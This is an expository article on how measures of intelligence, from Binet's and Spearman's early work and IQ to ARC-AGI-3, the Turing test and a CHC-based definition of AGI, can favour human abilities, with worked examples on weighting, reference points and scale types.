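# Measures of intelligence and whether they favour human abilities

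## What a measure of intelligence is and how it can favour humans

A measure of intelligence is a rule that assigns a score to a person, an animal or a machine. It consists of a set of tasks, a format for presenting them, weights for combining the results, and a unit for the score. Psychologists have built such measures for people since the early twentieth century, the best known being the intelligence quotient (IQ). Comparative psychologists adapted the idea to animals, and computer scientists now design their own tasks to test artificial intelligence (AI). People have nearly always chosen all of these parts, which raises the question of whether the scores measure intelligence in general or only similarity to humans. The answer bears on two common claims in public debate: that a machine is more or less intelligent than a person, and that machine intelligence is growing exponentially.

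The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The Foundation recorded how many moves members of the public needed in the games. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra later played 55 of the games that the Foundation keeps off the internet. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average.

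Ranking the same players on the same games by cost instead of moves reverses the order. The model's run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. Even a game that only two people in ten could finish would cost about $69 per success. The Foundation had reasons for counting moves, since a player who tries everything blindly uses many of them. Its paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that a player might save, and describes letting moves stand for all of them as an "opinionated decision".

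### From concept to test

Disputes over such results often fail to distinguish between a concept, a definition, a measure and a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates similar levels. It starts with a background concept and all its meanings, narrows that to an explicit definition, builds instruments to fit the definition, and then produces measurements. The researchers argue that this separation lets people debate what a word should mean without also debating whether a particular questionnaire or scoring rule works.

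The concept of intelligence is the loose idea most people share, which includes problem-solving, learning, good judgement and much else. A definition selects part of that idea. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) quotes with approval. A measure turns a definition into a rule for scores. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up how well an agent would do in every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can run that many environments, so getting an actual score requires a test, a finite procedure that estimates the measure. Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* says that a measure should ideally be formal, objective and practically realisable, but it is hard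 to make a formal and objective measure practical.

In one attempt at such a test, an agent must find and follow rewards that move between cells. *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, an article in The Conversation by researchers on the project, reports that some algorithms scored better than people on some versions of the test. The researchers took this as a reason to design more general tests. That response may well be right, but it uses a human lead to check whether the test works, which brings back the human reference point the project set out to avoid.

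Even a near-perfect test score can also leave open whether a system has the ability the test is meant to measure. GPT-6 Astra's best result on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 99.9%, but the Foundation still does not regard the model as an artificial general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and fixed goals.

### Four places where a human bias can enter

A measure of intelligence has an anthropocentric bias if it gives a system an unjustified advantage or disadvantage for being like or unlike humans. The bias can come from the choice of tasks, their format, how they are weighted, or the unit and reference point used to interpret the score.

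A measure of intelligence can favour humans through its choice of tasks. Holm and Banerjee (2024) point out in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* that dogs process sounds and smells far better than people do, yet people think themselves more intelligent because they have defined intelligence by the tasks they care about. Selecting tasks that people can complete can also favour humans, even if nobody intends it. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each candidate game, considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it, and sent the rest back to their developers. This excluded games that machines could win but people could not. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this filter and does not describe a typical person. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

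Format covers how a test presents a task and how the subject must respond. The mirror test, which looks for signs that an animal recognises its own reflection, suits only species with reasonable eyesight, as Shevlin and colleagues note. Tests of tool use suit animals that can grasp objects. An octopus can use its arms and an elephant its trunk, but a fish or a bird must use its mouth.

For a machine, the format includes the harness, the software around a model in a test, which controls, for instance, what the model remembers between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the Foundation's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its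 own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Failure under the official harness therefore showed the model's performance, meaning what it did on the test, but did not settle its competence, the underlying ability.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models. But François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, accepted settings of this kind as fair if they are general-purpose, open to every customer and clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. The Foundation now publishes results both under its own harness and under one that uses the provider's memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best scores under these are 62.7% and 99.9% respectively.

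When a score combines several abilities, the weights can decide who scores higher. Suppose a person gets 90 points for finding the way through a strange town and 20 for mental arithmetic, and a machine gets 40 and 100. With equal weights the machine wins by 70 to 55. If navigation counts three times as much as arithmetic, the person wins by 72.5 to 55. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that every choice of weights has this problem, because for any Model X that yields a precise score there will be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that yields a very different one. Some weights have a rationale. In the ARC-AGI-3 games the fifth level counts five times as much as the first, because the first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. But that reason applies within one game and doesn't help decide how much navigation should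 count relative to arithmetic.

The opening case turned on the unit, moves or dollars. A reference point can shift a score just as far. The ARC-AGI-3 score for a level is

score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of moves the machine made and *h* is a human baseline. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The Foundation then changed it to the upper median of the people who completed the level. Say the second-best person needed 10 moves, the upper-median person 14, and the machine 20. The machine scores 25% against the old baseline and 49% against the new one, and it has not played any differently. People who never finish a level do not enter the baseline at all, so it describes successful players only. The formula also caps the credit for beating the baseline, which means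 that a system ten times as efficient as people scores the same as one that is 15% more efficient.

The same unit can favour machines. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but does not count the reasoning a model does between them, however long or expensive, while the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

### Human-referenced does not mean biased

A measure is human-referenced if it defines its scores by comparison with human abilities or human scores. All the examples above are human-referenced in some respect, which is not a fault in itself. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the bias as applying human standards "without adequate justification", so whether a human-referenced measure is biased depends on what its scores are used for.

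An employer who wants to know whether a program can do a clerk's job can justify testing it on the things clerks do, because a program that cannot do them cannot do the job, even if it is good at other things. Ranking an octopus by the same tasks would be unfair without evidence that they draw on abilities an octopus also needs, or on some general capacity that clerical work reveals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a dolphin would be unfair to humans in the same way if it blamed them for their poor skills in its environment, where they cannot detect electrical fields or talk to dolphins by echolocation.

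Language models are a harder case than octopuses, because they learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is therefore the only proper yardstick for them, especially since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking driven by language. They reply that researchers may start with human abilities as a template for what to look for, but should not require a machine to resemble humans before crediting it with an ability. A program that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. This seems right, but it leaves open how researchers should score abilities for which humans offer no template.

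The same score can be fair for one purpose and biased for another. The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its games to show the remaining gap between machines and people. Admitting only games that people can solve is correct for that purpose. Using the score to measure the amount of intelligence in a system is a different purpose, and it requires a separate argument for excluding games that people cannot solve. Wallach and colleagues state the general rule that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context does not carry over to a new one, and its users have to examine it again.

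### What kind of number a score is

An unbiased score can still fail to support the claims people make with it. "Smarter", "smarter by the same amount again" and "twice as smart" are increasingly strong claims, and each needs a different kind of scale. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

| Scale | What has meaning | Temperature | Claim it permits |
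|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | order | a list of days from coldest to warmest | "B is smarter than A" |
| Interval | order and differences | degrees Celsius | "C is as much smarter than B as B is than A" |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | kelvin | "B is twice as smart as A" |

A day at 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than a day at 10°C, not twice as hot. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience, rather than the absence of heat. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two days are at about 293 K and 283 K, which gives the 3.5% difference. A temperature of 200 K is twice 100 K, and the ratio is the same in any other unit that starts at absolute zero. Differences can be compared even in Celsius. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit.

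A claim about scores is meaningful only if it stays true under every change to the scores that the scale allows. A ratio scale allows only multiplying every score by the same positive number. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, which moves the zero and changes the ratios between scores. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 500 carry the same information.

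The ARC-AGI-3 formula squares efficiency to punish wasteful play more heavily, but this can distort comparisons between players. On a single level, squaring preserves their order but changes the ratios between their scores. A machine that cuts its moves from 100 to 50 against a human baseline of 10 doubles its efficiency, but its score quadruples from 1% to 4%. When scores are averaged over levels, squaring can also change the order. Suppose that, on two levels of equal weight, one system reaches half of human efficiency on both, while another reaches 90% on one and fails the other. The first system would win by 50% to 45% without the square, but loses by 25% to 40.5% with it.

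Growth claims depend on the type of scale more than any others. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here Q₀ is the starting amount and T is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that grows by 10% a year doubles about every 7.3 years, whether it starts at one or at a million. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

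A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially assumes a ratio scale, one with a natural zero, because doubling is a ratio. If a room warms from 10°C to 20°C in one hour and to 40°C in the next, its Celsius temperature doubles every hour. In kelvin, the same temperatures are about 283, 293 and 313, so there is no doubling. If intelligence scores have no natural zero, a chart that shows them doubling every year may be just as misleading, since a change of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a more basic doubt. They argue that if intelligences can't be ranked in a single order from lower to higher, then whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence.

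Someone who wants to keep claiming that intelligence has doubled can count something with a true zero, such as computer operations per second or the hours a task would take a person. It is meaningful to say that such a count has doubled, but they still need to argue that twice the count means twice the intelligence. For example, the number of moves in a game has a true zero, and a player who learns to win in 10 moves instead of 20 has halved it, but calling that player twice as intelligent takes a further argument.

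## How intelligence has been defined since 1900

The definition of intelligence determines whether a player who wins in half as many moves is more intelligent, or even twice as intelligent. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions since 1900. Most began with a practical problem, which usually explains what the definition includes and leaves out.

### Schoolchildren, correlations and tests

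Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who first tried to measure intelligence, believed that it depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals"*). The French psychologist Alfred Binet rejected this view while working on how to decide which children belonged in planned classes for those who could not keep up at school. Doctors mostly relied on what parents told them, and parents had reasons to mislead them. Some wanted their child to stay in the regular school, and others wanted a place with free board and lodging.

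In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon (1905) proposed 30 short tests of increasing difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between esteem and affection. Binet took the core of intelligence to be judgement, which he also called good sense, initiative and the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances. He did not count sharp senses, since Helen Keller was deaf and blind and very intelligent. He did not count memory either, since he was observing a girl who remembered far more than he could and whom he still classed as an imbecile, at that time a clinical term.

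Binet argued that his scale ranked children's intelligence but did not strictly measure it, because two intellects cannot be laid side by side like lengths. In modern terms, the scale was ordinal, which he thought was good enough for practical needs. He also wanted to test natural intelligence apart from instruction, and believed he had managed to disregard everything a child had learned. Yet some of his tests drew on language and manners that children learn. One gives the child a minute to find rhymes for *obéissance*, and another asks what to do when somebody who has offended you asks to be excused. Children's experience also varied, and Binet himself met eight-year-old Parisians who had never seen a butterfly.

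A command of French words and manners was relevant to deciding who could follow lessons in Paris, but it is much weaker evidence of natural intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recounts that when Lewis Terman of Stanford University adapted the test, he had to revise it because the age norms for French children did not fit American children.

A year before Binet's paper, the British psychologist Charles Spearman had tried to avoid deciding in advance which mental activity deserved the name of intelligence. For Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), the question was how different abilities go together. He collected school ranks, teachers' impressions and children's opinions of each other's common sense, and he tested how well pupils could tell apart two nearly identical tones. He then calculated correlations. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and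 fall exactly together and 0 when they have no such relation. These are some of his figures from a preparatory school for boys:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | |

Every figure is positive, so a boy who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Suppose that a single ability, now known as *g* for general intelligence, contributes to all four subjects, and that each subject also needs something of its own that is no help in the rest. Two subjects then correlate only because both depend on *g*, and the size of the correlation is a product:

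r(A, B) = a × b

Here *a* is subject A's correlation with *g*, and *b* is subject B's. Nobody can observe *g* directly, but three subjects give three equations with three unknowns. The correlation with *g* is √(0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67), or about 0.98, for Classics, 0.84 for French and 0.79 for English.

Three subjects will nearly always fit a single factor, so testing the idea requires a fourth. The correlation of 0.70 between Classics and mathematics implies that mathematics correlates with *g* at 0.71, which predicts that mathematics will correlate with French at 0.60 and with English at 0.57. The observed values were 0.67 and 0.64, which is a fair fit because the correlations come from only about 22 boys and gaps of this size can arise by chance. Spearman, who used a different calculation and corrected for measurement error, found correlations with *g* of 0.99 for Classics, 0.86 for mathematics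 and 0.70 for music. He concluded that one common function, or group of functions, runs through all intellectual activity.

Spearman's correlations are real, but they do not prove that a single ability underlies them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same pattern could arise if each task drew on many small abilities and different tasks shared some of them. Spearman's ranking of school subjects by how closely they reflected general intelligence is also suspect. Classics (Latin and Greek) came first, at a school that prepared boys for Harrow. He was surprised to find it above English, but did not ask whether the school's priorities had put it there. Testa and Brandes (2024), in *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work, "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured"*, criticise him for ignoring how culture shapes what people count as intelligence.

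A more basic limit on using *g* to compare humans with anything else is that it describes how the members of a group differ, so a single machine tested on its own has no *g*. If all the boys had been equally able, there would have been no correlations and no *g*, however clever they were.

By the 1920s the United States Army had tested its recruits, and newspapers were lamenting that the average American had a "mental age" of 14. The journalist Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a ruler, although people have learned to isolate length and have not isolated intelligence. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring made a narrower claim, which he thought he could defend, that measurable intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test.

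Boring meant this line as a starting point for psychologists to use until observation allowed them to extend it, though people often quote it as a joke or a dogma. The definition also let him explain why a mental age of 14 was no disgrace: the tests measured one capacity that stops growing in adolescence, while skill and knowledge keep accumulating. He also likened intelligence to power in physics, the rate at which a machine does work. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and on this view they had taken longer than others to become competent.

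Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, call Boring's definition empty and circular, and it gives no reason for counting one test as an intelligence test and another as something else. Boring's partial answer was that a new test qualifies if people's results on it correlate with their results on the old ones. But then the oldest tests determine what counts as intelligence, including whatever knowledge of French manners or school Latin they happened to test. The rule also excludes every other species. Boring accepted that an animal's skill in a maze could not count as intelligence until it was shown to correlate with results on the human tests, which animals cannot take.

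### How far the experts agreed

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading researchers on what intelligence is. Most equated it with one or more specific abilities, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Thurstone named inhibition, analysis and perseverance, and remarked that a person with inhibition but not analysis can appear intelligent by keeping quiet. Terman wrote that a person is intelligent "in proportion as he is able to carry on abstract thinking" (quoted in Warne, 2018). In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921) also warned against defining intelligence only as the ability to pass the tests on a given scale. Boring proposed something close to that definition two years later.

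In his contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Edward Thorndike of Columbia University defined intellect as the ability to respond well, judged by truth or fact. Thorndike thought a 12-year-old American boy's test score predicted his "book-learning" rather well. It predicted less accurately how he would think about a machine he tended or crops he grew, and perhaps less accurately still how he would understand other people. Thorndike wanted psychologists to claim no more than such predictions had shown. By that standard, the tests would have been more a measure of fitness for school than of intelligence.

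Sternberg and Detterman (1986), in *What Is Intelligence?*, asked two dozen experts to define intelligence, as another group of experts had been asked to do in 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the 1921 group stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. The 1986 experts stressed these abilities too, along with metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking.

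Two groups later tried to define intelligence on behalf of the profession. In 1994 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement with 52 signatories, which described a "very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly and from experience. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association, led by Ulric Neisser, reported that individuals differ in how well they understand complex ideas, adapt to the environment, learn from experience, reason, and "overcome obstacles by taking thought". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reproduces both definitions.

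Both lists include reasoning, complex ideas and learning from experience, and this heavy overlap is good evidence that psychologists meant roughly the same thing by "intelligence". They did not agree on how the items fit together. Gottfredson's signatories defined intelligence as one general capability, whereas Neisser's sentence describes only ways in which people differ.

Other psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection contradict each other. Arthur Jensen treats intelligence as a general factor, while Anne Anastasi defines it as a composite of functions that a person needs to survive and advance "within a particular culture". Howard Gardner's definition also refers to problems and products that a cultural setting values. Definitions like Anastasi's and Gardner's are explicit about culture, but they make it impossible to compare two people from different cultures on one scale, let alone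 a person and a machine. The experts also disagreed about whether intelligence includes knowledge. Binet had tried to exclude it, while V. A. C. Henmon in 1921 defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would be intelligent under Henmon's definition.

### Definitions made with machines in mind

Computer scientists needed a definition that did not presuppose a human being. Alan Turing had avoided the need in 1950 by asking whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, attempted a definition in 1976. They required behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of the environment in any real situation, "within some limits of speed and complexity". Their definition still used humans as its reference point, because it described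 the scope of the behaviour they saw in people, who would not meet it without those limits.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help achieve goals. In 1985, Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, without specifying who must find them hard. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers but easy to see a cup on a cluttered table, and the reverse is true of simple machines. Reading "hard" as "hard for people" therefore implicitly ties the definition to human abilities.

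Some AI researchers wanted the definition of intelligence to include efficiency. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, wrote of the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reject this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The example is persuasive about how people use the word "intelligent", but less decisive about how to measure intelligence, since people do give credit for speed and most intelligence tests have a time limit.

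Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They condensed these into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition omits reasoning, planning and learning because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to achieving goals. An agent without them would fail in many environments, and an agent might succeed through capacities that humans lack.

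Legg and Hutter's definition in *Universal Intelligence* is the clearest attempt to keep what the human definitions have in common and drop what is specific to humans. It is not quite a neutral summary of the field, because they started from ten definitions chosen for their similar perspective and only afterwards compared the result with others. They set aside Terman's definition of intelligence as abstract thinking because it merely moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. That is fair, but "goals" and "a wide range" in their own definition need defining just as badly.

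### Four hard cases

A thermostat, a pocket calculator, a bacterium that outbreeds every other organism and a chess program that can do nothing else are each good at something, but few people would call any of them very intelligent. The table gives one interpretation of how each definition applies to them.

| Definition | Thermostat | Calculator | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
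| Judgement (Binet) | out | out | out | out |
| *g* (Spearman) | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| What the tests test (Boring) | no answer | full marks in arithmetic, nothing else | no answer | no answer |
| Ability to adapt to the environment (*World Book Encyclopedia*) | arguably in | out | in, near the top | out |
| Solving hard problems (Minsky) | out | in, if "hard" means hard for people | out | in |
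| Computational part of achieving goals (McCarthy) | in, barely | in, barely | in, barely | in, to some degree |
| Goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | almost nothing | almost nothing | depends on which goals count | very little |

A thermostat has a goal of sorts, keeping a room warm enough, and it acts on the world to reach that goal by switching on the heating. It therefore counts as intelligent under McCarthy's definition, though he allows for degrees, so its intelligence can be very slight. Legg and Hutter's "wide range" gives a stronger reason to rate it low, because a thermostat controls only one quantity and would be useless if the goal changed from warming the air to drying it.

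A good sign of intelligence in people can be worthless in a machine. Spearman thought a child's rank in the arithmetic class was a more reliable sign of general intelligence than an impression of "brightness". The inference has some force among children, because those who are good at sums tend to be good at other things. A calculator would outrank them all, but that correlation does not hold for a device built only to do sums. Legg and Hutter note that people once saw memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, and now see them as trivial for a machine. People sometimes change the standard just because a machine has met it, but there is a good reason to do so here, since the calculator fails at everything else. It is then excluded for its lack of generality, however difficult the sums are.

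Definitions based on adaptation are the least able to exclude bacteria. Legg and Hutter observe that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. McCarthy's "computational part" handles this well, since bacteria succeed mostly by dividing fast and tolerating harsh conditions, which involves little computation. Legg and Hutter's own definition is more vulnerable to the problem than they acknowledge. Bacteria thrive in a wide range of environments, including soil, hot springs and the human gut, and if reproduction is the goal, they do better than people. Excluding them requires varied goals as well as varied environments. The three recurring features in the collection include that requirement, but the final definition keeps only the plural "goals".

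The bacterial case also leaves some doubt about which agent is meant. A single cell adjusts its behaviour only a little, but the lineage adapts a great deal because variants that cope badly die out. A definition that refers to "an agent" does not settle whether a lineage is one.

The definitions differ most sharply on chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By Minsky's definition it was intelligent, at least as long as chess counted as a hard problem. Legg and Hutter's definition ranks it very low because, as they point out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. The low ranking matches the intuition that led people to stop calling the calculator intelligent, but the definition can also count against humans. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input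 from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter allow that a person might not score so far above some learning algorithms across a wide enough range of environments.

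## Scores that compare machines with people

Researchers have usually compared machines with people by taking a standard that people already meet, often the IQ test, and checking whether the machines meet it too. They have seldom waited for an agreed definition of intelligence.

### How IQ works

An IQ score is norm-referenced, which means that it states a person's position within a tested population. The publisher of a test gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and places the ranks on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15:

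IQ = 100 + 15z

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between a person's rank and the middle of the curve. Suppose 1,000 adults take a 60-question test. Someone who answers 41 questions correctly and outscores 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the middle, so *z* is 1 and the IQ is 115. Someone who answers 47 correctly and outscores 97.7% has a *z* of 2 and an IQ of 130.

| IQ | z | People who score at least this high |
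|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

The number of correct answers has a true zero, but converting it to a rank discards that zero. An IQ of 0 would be a very rare rank, 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, and not an absence of intelligence. Ratios between IQs have no meaning either, because they depend on the mean and standard deviation the publisher chooses. If these were 500 and 100 instead of 100 and 15, two people with IQs of 70 and 140 would score 300 and about 767, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 2. Even the equal steps between IQs come from the bell curve that the publisher imposes on the ranks. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) therefore treat IQ as an ordinal measure in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*

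Scores at the top of the IQ scale are guesswork. A sample of 1,000 contains one or two people at 145 or above, so the publisher has almost nobody against whom to check higher scores. One person in 76 billion would reach an IQ of 200, but only about a ninth that many people are alive, and the best performer in the world would score about 195. A machine that answers all 60 questions correctly has only shown that it can beat everyone in the sample. IQ is also poor at recording growth, because if everyone answered ten more questions correctly next year, the publisher's next sample would still average 100.

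A person's score of 145 is also evidence of abilities outside the test, since people who do well on such questions tend to do well at school and in many jobs. Psychologists established those links by studying people, and they might not hold for machines.

### Machines that take IQ tests

A student project gave an early reason for doubt. In 2003 Sanghi and the computer scientist David Dowe published a program of about 960 lines, with a list of 25,143 words, that took standard IQ tests. It looked for a few kinds of pattern, such as a number series that grows by doubling and subtracting one (3, 5, 9, 17, 33) or a prefix or suffix that completes several words. For every other type of question, the researchers gave it the score of a random guess. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program still beat the human average of 100 on some tests, including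 some it had not seen before.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had surveyed experts on intelligence with Sternberg in 1986, proposed IQ tests for machines in 2011, soon after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have intelligence researchers compile a special set of tests to measure Watson's IQ. He proposed two levels of test. At the harder level, programmers would not know in advance what kinds of question to expect, and he would call only machines that passed it "truly intelligent".

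Detterman's rule addresses programs built for the exam, but someone still has to choose the questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected examiners to drop tasks machines could already do and keep changing the tests as machines improved. They compared the result to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle with distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Reading distorted letters separates people from some programs, but it is hardly any use for judging which people are intelligent.

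Their deeper objection is that machines have no normative population. A psychologist can call a question hard because few people answer it correctly, but a programmer can write a program that fails every easy question and gets the hard ones right. Borrowing Spearman's *g* from people does not help either. Arithmetic's weak relation to *g* in people might be a reason to discount a machine's skill at it, but simple programs also do well at completing series, which is strongly related to *g*.

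Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built a test from series whose difficulty depended on the length of the shortest program that generates them, so they did not need human scores to rate their difficulty. People's results correlated strongly with their IQs, but a 960-line program later scored slightly higher than people did. So a mathematical basis for the questions does not make a test reliable for machines.

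Despite these results, a machine's IQ score can still have some value. A program not designed for such tests or trained on similar questions would give stronger evidence by passing them than the 2003 program did. But that evidence would concern only the abilities the questions require, and a score of 130 or 145 would add nothing to a list of the questions the machine answered correctly.

### The imitation game

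In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The test has no score. A machine succeeds by resembling a person, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo regard it as a test of humanity. A highly intelligent alien would fail if it answered questions about its childhood honestly.

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the best-known version of this objection in 1990. He suggested asking how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers think it a bad one because its sounds remind them of other words, and they learned those associations by growing up among English speakers. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass a thorough test. The test would therefore detect human experience, and failing it would show very little about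 a machine's intelligence.

Language models have weakened one half of that argument. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that judges asked to pick the human out of a pair chose OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, according to Erika Johnson of the university. GPT-4.5 had never eaten breakfast, but it had learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had, and that text contains many of their associations. French could reply that the judges did not ask enough questions like his. Either way, his claim about what the test detects still holds. A perfect copy of a person would win half the time. A machine that wins 73% of the time fits the judges' idea of a person better than people do, but that does not make it more intelligent than they are.

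Turing's imitation game can be defended as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so that passing shows intelligence but failing does not show a lack of it. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person, but said this need not matter if the machine played the game well. The interrogator may ask about anything, so a long conversation with an expert covers far more ground than most examinations, though a short one with a lenient judge covers much less. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

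The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects even the strict version in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He uses the old example of a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Such a table would pass, but nobody would call it intelligent. It would also be impossible to build, since 26 letters and a space can form about 10^1431 texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin regards the size as irrelevant, because the example only has to show that intelligence and good answers are different things.

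That argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as giving good answers. It is much weaker against someone who treats good answers as evidence of intelligence, because any machine people can actually build has to produce its replies more efficiently, and its method may well involve reasoning. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system that gives good answers can be quite small, and cites language models as proof. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

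### Lists of human abilities

A more recent approach avoids relying on a single kind of performance. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reference to a well-educated adult, whose mental abilities a machine has to equal in both range and strength. They take their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which descends from Spearman's work on correlations and arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Ten broad abilities carry 10% each:

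| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

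The project's website gives scores for only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) was still using them in November 2026. The scores are out of date as a description of AI, but they show how the measure works.

The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile because a sum can hide a severe weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares totals under different ways of combining the abilities. The choice of method affects claims about progress. Adding the points gives GPT-5 twice GPT-4's score, but multiplying the ten scores would give both models zero because neither could store new long-term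 memories.

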